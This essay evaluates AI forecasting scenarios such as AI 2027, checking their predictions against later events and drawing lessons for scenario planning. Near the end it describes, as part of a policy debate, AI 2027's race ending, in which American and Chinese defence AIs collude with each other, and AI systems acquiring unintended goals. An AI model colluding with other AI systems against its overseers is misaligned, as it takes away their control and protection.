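A grader begins by listing the scenario's checkable claims and their dates, then decides which of them the conclusion depends on, because a scenario can get many trivial things right and still be wrong about what matters. Before looking up the results, the grader should decide what source will settle each claim, how late an event can be and still count, and what counts as partly right. The grader should also compare each claim with a simple forecast, such as that the recent trend will continue or that nothing will change, because a correct prediction deserves little credit if anyone could have made it.

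Even listing a scenario's predictions requires judgment. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), written by an outsider, also used a language model to list the scenario's predictions, and the model found two valid ones that the outsider had missed.

The table lists four claims from *AI 2027*. The first three outcomes come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and the last from the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

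| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened | Why it matters to the story |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, reaches 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent | A minor sign of progress towards automated coding |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Helps to pay for larger systems |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months among American companies, by the team's estimate | Affects whether the leader can afford to slow down |
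| China combines its AI projects and gives priority to computing power in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Tightens the race |

The SWE-bench prediction in *AI 2027* did worse than a forecast of no change. Predicting that the score would stay at 72 per cent would have been wrong by 2.5 points, while *AI 2027* was wrong by 10.5. Its revenue prediction did much better. By comparison, forecasters in the 2025 survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

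The claims about the race matter more to the conclusion. A closer race than the story describes supports its warning about haste. But it also casts doubt on the slowdown ending, because if several companies are level, slowing one may just give the lead to another. China's failure to act on the story's schedule removes one source of pressure, but American companies still compete with each other.

Another prediction shows why the grading rule has to be set in advance. *AI 2027* predicted valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion by October. The prediction was wrong if the month must be exact, but right if a six-month delay is allowed. Measured by speed, the rise took about three times as long as predicted. All three rules are reasonable, so a grader who picks one after seeing the results can choose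 the verdict.

The choice of comparison can also change the result. METR's 80 per cent time horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the team's model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It has grown at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that the team first shared. The first comparison is better for judging the model, but the second is fairer for judging what the team told its readers.

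### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the 2021 scenario's publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. The outsider's evaluation is more informative because it scores 35 predictions separately.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
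|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluation lists totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong predictions, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. By the yearly figures, Kokotajlo got 54 per cent of the predictions fully right, and he wrote them more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The share fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024.

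The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go by. Two of the most impressive predictions were that the models of 2024 would not be much bigger than those of 2023, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The clearest mistakes included the predictions that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024 and that many new factories would ease the chip shortage. The grader found only seven new chip factories for 2022 to 2024, three of which seemed able to make chips relevant to AI. Claims about technology generally did better than claims about society. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

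The marks are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's later co-author. A reader noticed that the model cited to support the prediction about the largest training run had used less than a tenth of the predicted compute, and suggested a better example that had used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Kokotajlo's comments on the evaluation also show how easily a prediction can be stretched to fit events. He had expected the internet to split into separate political camps. He joked that things might be "basically on track" because Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social, then added that many left-wing people still used Twitter. A less candid author could have left out that counterexample.

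### The record of *AI 2027* so far

The AI Futures Project graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* by pace. If something predicted to take 12 months takes 18, the pace is about 67 per cent. In February 2026 the team put the overall pace at roughly 65 per cent and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The team admitted that some of the qualitative predictions were easy. For example, companies were already training models to follow a written list of rules when the scenario came out.

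The overall figure depends on how the team averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category first and then across categories. It gave computing power less weight because it was more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of it, which is a sensible reason. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent and their median is 84 per cent, both higher than the team's headline figure.

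By August the team had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used about 75 per cent for his own forecast. The list of predictions had changed, so the rise does not show that progress sped up. The team had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a record of accuracy should include them.

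The team reported its mistakes. The largest was in its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, as measured by a particular survey. It wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but marking rules exist to stop people from changing the measure after a bad result.

The prediction that matters most to the story's conclusion is also among the hardest to grade. The scenario predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will make research on AI methods 1.9 times as fast. In February the team thought this was behind schedule, mainly because it had overestimated the effect at the start. An experiment by METR had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down. Estimates of the current effect on coding vary widely. Another METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast,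 but METR thinks that people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic gave estimates that averaged 4 times, which may well be too high. Kokotajlo settled on 2. The effect on AI research as a whole is smaller, because faster programmers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The AI Futures Project said it wished it had better estimates.

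Some outsiders have been more generous than the scenario's authors. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, called the predictions for the middle of that year substantially vindicated and put progress about one month behind the scenario. But those predictions were only a few months old, so a one-month delay was proportionally large. If something predicted to take four months takes five, progress is at 80 per cent of the predicted pace, and at that pace what was forecast to take two years would take two and a half.

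The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), maintained by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the team, has a longer list. In April 2026 it covered 53 predictions: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The tracker combines the first three groups to get 27 of 53, or 51 per cent. The share rises to 61 per cent if the predictions that can't yet be tested are left out, and to 87 per cent if the emerging ones are left out too. Confirmed predictions alone make up only 26 per cent of the 53. The tracker has no category for failed predictions, so the worst possible mark is "behind". AI agents collect the evidence, and the person who approves their changes is open about hoping to create a sense of urgency.

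The tracker's maker thinks the risks in *AI 2027* are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws about a year before an AI does so in the story. But finding such flaws is itself a capability, so the pattern may mean only that capabilities have arrived in a different order than in the story.

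Kokotajlo also uses the pace to forecast when AI will take over coding. He expects this in mid-2027 if events move at 75 per cent of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. He first checks that events haven't taken an entirely different direction, which is necessary because a pace is meaningful only if events are following roughly the same path as the story. Even then, progress could keep up a good pace until shortly before it levelled off. A pace also makes no sense for something that may never happen, such as China combining its AI projects.

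### The record of sparser forecasts

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions each year for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48 per cent right, or 57 per cent with half credit for partly right predictions. Scored the same way, *What 2026 Looks Like* gets 54 per cent, or 67 per cent with half credit, although some of its predictions were for three years ahead. But one of its predictions was that excitement about AI would be building in 2022, which was not hard to foresee. Nobody has rated the difficulty of both sets of predictions on one scale, so the gap is weak evidence that scenarios do better.

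Participants in the survey of forecasters predicted a SWE-bench score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score, so the story format alone can't explain the error. Other sparse forecasts have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

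A numerical model without a story can also go badly wrong. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200 per cent. She had said she was least certain about this input. According to Alexander, this error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to make the whole estimate wrong.

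Sparse forecasts do make it easier to attach probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five areas that AI might manage by the end of the year, an easier one with about an 80 per cent chance and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. If these probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks. Nine successes would suggest that the probabilities were too low, though ten related tasks are too few to prove it.

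When a scenario gives no probabilities, a grader may not know whether a missed prediction counts against its author's beliefs. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the *AI 2027* authors said that the story's pace was at roughly the 80th percentile of how fast progress might be. This author therefore gave about an 80 per cent chance to slower progress. Progress at 65 or 75 per cent of the story's pace would miss the story's dates but fit that view well.

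### Rival stories

In titotal's *Slopworld 2035*, a rival to *AI 2027*, AI remains less capable than people but does great harm because hype, greed and overconfidence lead people to rely on it for work it does badly. In both stories, companies race to use AI before anyone understands it well, but the stories differ on how capable it becomes. A reader could find either one believable, so coherence is not much of a reason to prefer one, though evidence about AI's abilities can still make one more likely than the other.

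*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), the sceptical post that the *AI 2027* author was answering, lists predictions instead of telling a story. It predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers and will not substantially speed up software projects. It also rejects *AI 2027*'s claim that people will be able to make games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. The *AI 2027* author agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, so the two sides disagreed less about the most likely course of events than their texts suggest.

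An early correct prediction supports a scenario only if rival accounts gave it a lower probability. Suppose *AI 2027* gave an 80 per cent chance to AI agents being impressive but unreliable in 2025, and a sceptical scenario gave it 70 per cent. A reader who had thought the two scenarios equally likely should then raise the probability of *AI 2027* from 50 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or 53 per cent. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the two teams, describes a much better test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed if what they call strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. But that test may come too late for anyone who must choose a policy now.

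### What the early results can support

The predictions graded so far mostly concern 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the conclusion of *AI 2027* depends on steps that come in 2027, including AI taking over AI research and acquiring goals that its makers did not intend. A reader of the team's first grading pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. A long period of good behaviour would not prove that the model's goals were right. Success with the early predictions is some evidence that the team understands AI trends, but very little evidence about what goals an AI will have.

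One wrong prediction can also matter more than several correct ones. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard that grades eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, another detailed account of AI's near future. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade. The grader thinks this error damages the essay's central argument about geopolitics, which a count of correct predictions would not show. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can hold the grader to it.

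People remember *What 2026 Looks Like* partly because its predictions did well. If twenty people each wrote a scenario with a 10 per cent chance of looking impressive four years later by luck, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Kokotajlo knew the field well, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. But he says dozens of other people could have written something as accurate, and nobody can check that claim because they didn't.

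Forecasters can also correct mistakes before publication. Kokotajlo recalls that an early draft of *AI 2027* had SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, becoming law. The bill did not become law, and the published story has no meaningful regulation of AI. The team was right to correct the draft, but the failed prediction does not appear in any of the gradings.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test than its predecessor in one respect, because it became famous before anyone knew whether its predictions were right, but one more scenario is still a small sample. A better study would include obscure scenarios too, such as the 15 or so entries to the team's contest, and have someone with no ties to the writers set the scoring rules before the end of 2027.

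## How many branches to consider and how much detail to give each

Planners have to decide how many futures to consider and how fully to describe each one before anyone has scored enough scenarios to show which kind works best. Each added branch takes time they could spend improving the plan. A simple rule is to add a branch or a detail only if it could change what somebody does.

### Testing a new branch

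Suppose a planner must choose between plans X and Y. Over the branches already on the list, X has an expected loss of 10 and Y an expected loss of 14, in millions of pounds. Someone then proposes a new branch in which X would lose 100 and Y would lose 20. If the new branch has probability p, the expected losses become

X: 10 × (1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 90p

Y: 14 × (1 − p) + 20p = 14 + 6p

Y is better once p exceeds 4/84, or about 4.8 per cent. As in the choice between the flood wall and the old bank, the planner only needs to know whether p is above or below that threshold. Long arguments about a probability close to the threshold are also a waste of time, because a mistake there adds little to the expected loss. If the true figure is 4 per cent and the planner chooses Y after estimating 6, the expected loss rises by only 0.64, compared with 12.8 if the true figure is 20 per cent and the planner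 keeps X.

Splitting the new branch into ten variants with the same losses should change nothing, since their probabilities still add up to p, but it can mislead the planner in two ways. The planner may give the ten variants more total probability than the single branch, as happens when people start by giving every category an equal share. Or the planner may test each variant separately, find that each has only a 1 per cent chance, and drop all ten, although together they have a 10 per cent chance and should change the plan. The planner can avoid both mistakes by grouping branches that would have the same effect on the plans before testing them.

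Some frightening branches fail the test. If both plans would lose 1,000 in a new branch, X remains the better choice however likely the branch is. The branch matters only if someone can devise another plan that does better in it. Suppose plan Z has an expected loss of 11 over the existing branches but would lose only 200 in the new one. Z is then better than X if the new branch's probability exceeds about 0.12 per cent. The test should therefore include plans that people could make, as well as those they are already considering.

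Details can be tested in the same way. A hospital deciding whether to buy a generator needs to know how long a power cut might last, because a generator with two days' fuel will run out on the third day. The hospital doesn't need to know whether criminals or an AI system caused the power cut, but the police do. The same scenario can therefore have too much detail for one reader and too little for another.

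Convergence Analysis describes just three branches that Anthropic has used, in which making AI safe is easy, moderately difficult or extremely difficult. Anthropic plans to develop safety techniques and ways to measure how safe a system is. If safety is easy, the measurements would show that the systems are safe. If it is extremely difficult, they would help convince others of the danger. The three branches are worth distinguishing because the research has a different use in each. The economist Anton Korinek considered three branches for timing: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about 5. Combining the two sets gives nine branches, but a planner needs all nine only if difficulty and timing interact.

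### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

The test is much less helpful when the possible losses are enormous. The table shows how the line moves as X's loss in the new branch increases, with everything else in the first example unchanged.

| X's loss in the new branch | Probability above which Y is better |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.41% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 0.004% |

In the last row, the choice depends on whether the branch's probability is above or below 1 in 25,000. Nobody has the evidence to judge this for an unprecedented event, so a barely defensible supposition determines the plan. The loss is also a guess, and anyone who can make the disaster sound ten times worse lowers the threshold by another factor of ten. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises or threatens something so vast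 that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight Institute essay that some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. They add that cost-benefit analysis with infinite values tends to produce absurd conclusions. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that people can defend almost any further spending on safety as a precaution by mentioning a catastrophic possibility.

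Many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are larger than this. The medians in the 2022 forecasting tournament were 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts. If those were the probabilities of the new branch, the two groups would choose different plans when X stood to lose 1,000, but the same plan when it stood to lose 10,000 or more. Critics who reject such figures mostly object that they lack support, which can be as true of 3 per cent as of 0.003 per cent. Tiny probabilities are mainly a problem for narrower branches, such as a particular kind of attack by a particular kind of AI.

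One response is to ignore any branch below a fixed limit, such as one chance in 10,000. This defeats the mugger, but the result depends on how someone describes the danger. Someone can split a disaster with a 1 per cent chance into a thousand variants with one chance in 100,000 each, and the planner would ignore them all. Dividing time has the same effect, since a risk of one in 20,000 a year is below the limit but adds up to about 0.5 per cent over a century. Another response is to cap the size of the loss that counts. With a cap of 10,000, the line never falls below 0.04 per cent, but the planner would spend nothing extra to avoid a disaster ten times worse than the cap.

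Another response is that anyone who imagines a future in which X is ruinous should look equally hard for one in which Y is. A law that slows AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay the AI tools that would have stopped an epidemic. If Y would lose 100,000 in the opposite branch, Y is the better plan only if the original branch is more likely than its opposite by about four chances in 100,000. Looking for opposite branches corrects for a one-sided imagination, but a difference that small is no easier to judge than the original probability. People can also abuse this method by inventing an opposite for any warning. A smoke alarm with faulty wiring could start a fire, but that danger doesn't cancel out the danger of having no alarm. Someone who claims that opposite branches are equally likely needs evidence for that too.

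The most practical response is to look for a cheap precaution. Suppose that by spending an extra 0.1, the planner could reduce X's loss in the new branch from 100,000 to 50. If the branch is imaginary, the planner has wasted only 0.1. LawAI, a legal research group, makes a similar case for keeping the government's options open. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them, and that a technology so important to national security will need some government oversight. These assumptions can be disputed, but they don't depend on a particular date or story.

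People can imagine more disasters than they can prepare for. A hundred precautions that each add 0.1 to the expected loss of plan X would double it. The planner must therefore choose among them, which again requires some idea of which disasters are more likely. It is also easy to underestimate a precaution's drawbacks when they are hard to see. Sarma and colleagues mention safety rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, and research that nobody can count because the rules kept it from being done.

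Planners can reduce this difficulty by starting with precautions that help in several branches, because the probabilities of those branches add up. Sometimes no cheap precaution exists and the choice depends on whether a probability is above or below one in 25,000. Planners should then admit that the calculation can't settle the decision and that they have to judge how much risk to accept.

### Finding where a plan fails

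Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method in which analysts start with a plan and look for what would make it fail before they write any scenarios. They do this without first trying to agree on what is likely to happen.

Suppose a government plans to wait until an AI system shows a dangerous ability and then introduce safeguards. The analysts first choose the uncertain factors, build a model of how they affect the result, and define failure, which here means that the ability becomes freely available before the safeguards are ready. The ability might take 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 24 months to become freely available, and the government might take 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 months to respond. The analysts also include four possible rates of economic growth and five possibilities for which country leads in AI. This makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 600 futures.

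Next, a computer runs the plan through all 600, and the plan fails in 380. The analysts then look for the conditions these failures share, using software if there are many factors. Here, the plan fails whenever the government responds more slowly than the ability spreads, regardless of economic growth or which country leads. The analysts therefore need to write only one scenario about this condition, perhaps called "too late", to cover all 380 failures.

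Finally, the analysts change the plan and run it again. If officials drafted the safeguards in advance and saved six months, the plan would fail in 260 futures instead of 380. The government can then decide whether that improvement is worth the cost. It may still need to judge how likely it is to be too late, which is a much narrower question than how likely an entire story is. The analysts chose which values to include and did not say how likely each one was, so the 380 failures don't mean the plan has a 63 per cent chance of failing.

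This method lets analysts consider many futures with very little storytelling. Each future is a row of four numbers, so nobody has to imagine it in detail or find it believable, and vivid writing can't make it seem more likely. The analysts add detail only after they know which conditions matter, and only as much as readers need to understand how the plan would fail.

The search can't find failures that involve something missing from the model. Polyscene's model of shipping through Panama, for example, contained no railway. The definition of failure also depends on what the planners value. For AI, Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has a validated model of how advances would change society. The method is therefore better suited to a limited question, such as whether a government can respond in time, than to whether future AI systems will seek power. On that second question, the 600 runs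 would mostly repeat the analysts' assumptions.

### What British energy planners missed

Old energy scenarios give some evidence of which branches planners leave out. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues compared twelve British scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002 with what later happened. One of them, the government's 1995 projections, combined three rates of economic growth with two oil prices to produce six scenarios. Actual energy demand ended up outside the range of all six.

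The planners mostly varied quantities that were easy to enter into a model, such as growth and fuel prices. In the 1980s and 1990s, the government privatised the gas and electricity industries and opened their markets to competition, which greatly affected the country's energy supply. None of the exercises from that time considered this change. The planners also paid little attention to the decline of heavy industry, and every exercise assumed steady economic growth. Adding a branch in which the government no longer ran the industry would probably have given them more to think about than adding another oil price.

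An unlikely branch was useful, though, because it exposed a bad assumption about gas. In 1982, researchers at the University of Birmingham included scenarios in which Britain had no nuclear power. Most planners then thought that gas was too valuable to burn in power stations, but removing nuclear power drew attention to how large a part gas could play. Britain never gave up nuclear power, but it did later turn to gas, mainly because of concern about air pollution from coal.

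A planner who strictly applied the rule about adding branches in 1982 might have dropped the branch as too unlikely to affect any decision, because nobody knew in advance what it would reveal. It therefore makes sense to include one or two branches that remove an assumption shared by all the others, especially if a model is already running and another case takes little extra work.

Trutnevyte and colleagues also found that the exercises together covered a wider range than any one of them did alone. After the government forecast high energy demand in 1978, an environmental research institute and Friends of the Earth produced scenarios with low demand, and the government then revised its forecast in response. Planners who want more breadth may therefore do better to borrow a critic's branches than to add more of their own. But the critics missed the market reforms too. The comparison also covers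 only one industry in one country, and it is easier to see which changes mattered in hindsight.

### RAND's advice on AI futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners concentrate on AI futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences, and would be hard to deal with, particularly those for which preparation is poor. The focus on poor preparation fits the decision test well, because if a government already has a good plan for a future, another scenario about it is unlikely to change what officials do, even if that future is likely and dangerous.

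They also recommend setting triggers that would make planners reconsider their assumptions. Their examples include an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume advanced AI is decades away. But they warn against treating these triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone has led to a dramatic change in policy. It is hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and people often disagree about what crossing it means. A trigger that requires officials to hold a review by a certain date avoids part of this problem, because the officials don't have to know the right response beforehand.

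The evidence needed before acting depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials should act on a model's ability to help design a dangerous pathogen as soon as the ability exists, without waiting for the model to go on sale. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before they expand support for workers, but they have to build the system for delivering that support years earlier. For each branch, a planner can ask whether the first useful warning would leave enough time to act. If so, the branch may need only a trigger for now. Otherwise, the planner has to decide whether to prepare in advance.

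The report gives reasons for the advice but doesn't test whether planners who follow it do better. Language models wrote the draft, and the researchers who checked it corrected several kinds of error, including references to papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots.

The report also omits a branch that its own advice seems to require, a long period of stagnation. It mostly assumes that investment and progress in AI will continue, though perhaps at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues say that long stagnation is possible and would greatly change the strategic situation, but they don't develop this scenario in detail. A government that had spent heavily preparing for rapid progress would want to know what to do if progress stopped.

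### Resilience and speculative risks

Planners can also reduce the number of branches they need by making society better able to cope with many kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and make it the centre of their policy proposals in *AI as Normal Technology*. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening helps stop an attacker whether the instructions came from an AI system or a textbook, so planners don't have to predict which.

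Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but this figure reflected imprecise measurements, and better ones settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor regard nuclear war as different because its probability mostly reflects events that nobody can yet know. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Since they also reject assigning probabilities to such risks, they prefer policies that people with different views of AI can accept.

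In the 2026 essay that the Berkman Klein Center announced, they compare resilience with restricting who can have powerful AI. Such restrictions depend on a single barrier, which could be broken by one discovery that made AI much cheaper to train. They think restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by at most a few months. Software companies instead learned to cope with internet attacks by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and fixing problems faster. They concede that this was painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

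Resilience may be hard to achieve even if each measure seems modest. The two authors explain that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all three. By contrast, a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. A plan that works in every branch on paper may therefore fail because nobody carries it out, and a planner should include that possibility when estimating the plan's losses.

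The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that speculative risks form a separate category. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On one forecasting site, a quarter of them put its probability before 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter put it above 40 per cent. Forecasts of nuclear war and of AI risk could also both change if we learned facts that are now unknown, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own. This is a strong reply, because the asteroid forecast improved when astronomers learned more, and a forecast of nuclear war could too. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that the AI case is harder, so there may still be a difference of degree.

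The reply also compares the dismissal of speculative risks with early reactions to COVID-19. In March 2020, some people argued that a global pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. The AI Futures Project thinks they should have acted on their best guess, and objects to the idea that enough uncertainty is a reason to "act as if you're certain that it's safe". This is right in general, but the example shows less about AI because epidemiologists had records of earlier pandemics and could count new cases every day, while nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't recommend doing nothing, since they support early warning systems.

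The more important disagreement is whether resilience would work in the worst branch. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use AI against attackers, and they think the same defences would help against a misaligned system. The AI Futures Project answers that these defences fail if the defenders' AI is misaligned too. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems, which are supposed to protect their countries from each other, make a deal between themselves instead.

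Under the decision test, adding the misaligned-defender branch doesn't change the case for transparency rules, incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because both sides support them. It could change decisions about how widely to release the most powerful models, or whether to rely on AI systems for defence. Even there, the disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the AI Futures Project doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies' own systems alone. It expects the companies' systems to become dangerous first. A government can therefore begin with the measures both sides support, and save its detailed scenarios for the few choices that depend on who is right.

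### When to stop

A planner can combine these ideas in a short procedure.

1. List the available plans and estimate how each would do in the futures people usually expect.
2. Look for conditions in which the preferred plan fails, with a model if a good one exists, and ask critics to do the same. Group the conditions that would affect the plans in the same way.
3. For each group, work out how likely it would have to be for another plan to become better. Keep it as a branch if a defensible probability range reaches that line.
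4. If the line is too low for anyone to judge, look for a cheap precaution, and examine the opposite branch just as carefully.
5. Give each branch enough detail to explain how the plan fails and what the first warning would be. Remove any other detail unless taking it out would change somebody's decision.
6. Add one branch that removes an assumption all the others share, and keep some resources for events that fit none of them.
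7. Stop when people with different outlooks can no longer suggest a branch that would change the plan. Set a date for a review, and triggers for an earlier one.

Trutnevyte and colleagues cite the old psychological finding that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. A planner who ends up with twenty branches should therefore check whether some call for the same action and can be merged. The computer search can still cover thousands of futures, because nobody has to remember them.

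This procedure will sometimes leave out the branch that happens. Suppose the planner in the first example gives the new branch a 3 per cent chance, drops it and keeps plan X. On those figures this is the right decision, since the expected loss is 12.7 with X and 14.2 with Y. But if the branch happens, the planner loses 100 instead of the 20 they would have lost with Y. Someone who makes many such decisions and judges the probabilities correctly should expect this about three times in a hundred.

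Being unprepared can add to the loss. Staff who have never considered a situation may take longer to recognise it, and unlike the Shell managers, who had already thought about an oil shortage, they have no earlier thinking to draw on. If their confusion raised X's loss from 100 to 160 and left Y's at 20, the probability above which a branch is worth keeping would fall from 4.8 to 2.8 per cent, so a branch with a 3 per cent chance would be worth keeping. Before dropping a branch, a planner should therefore estimate how much would be lost if it took everyone by surprise.
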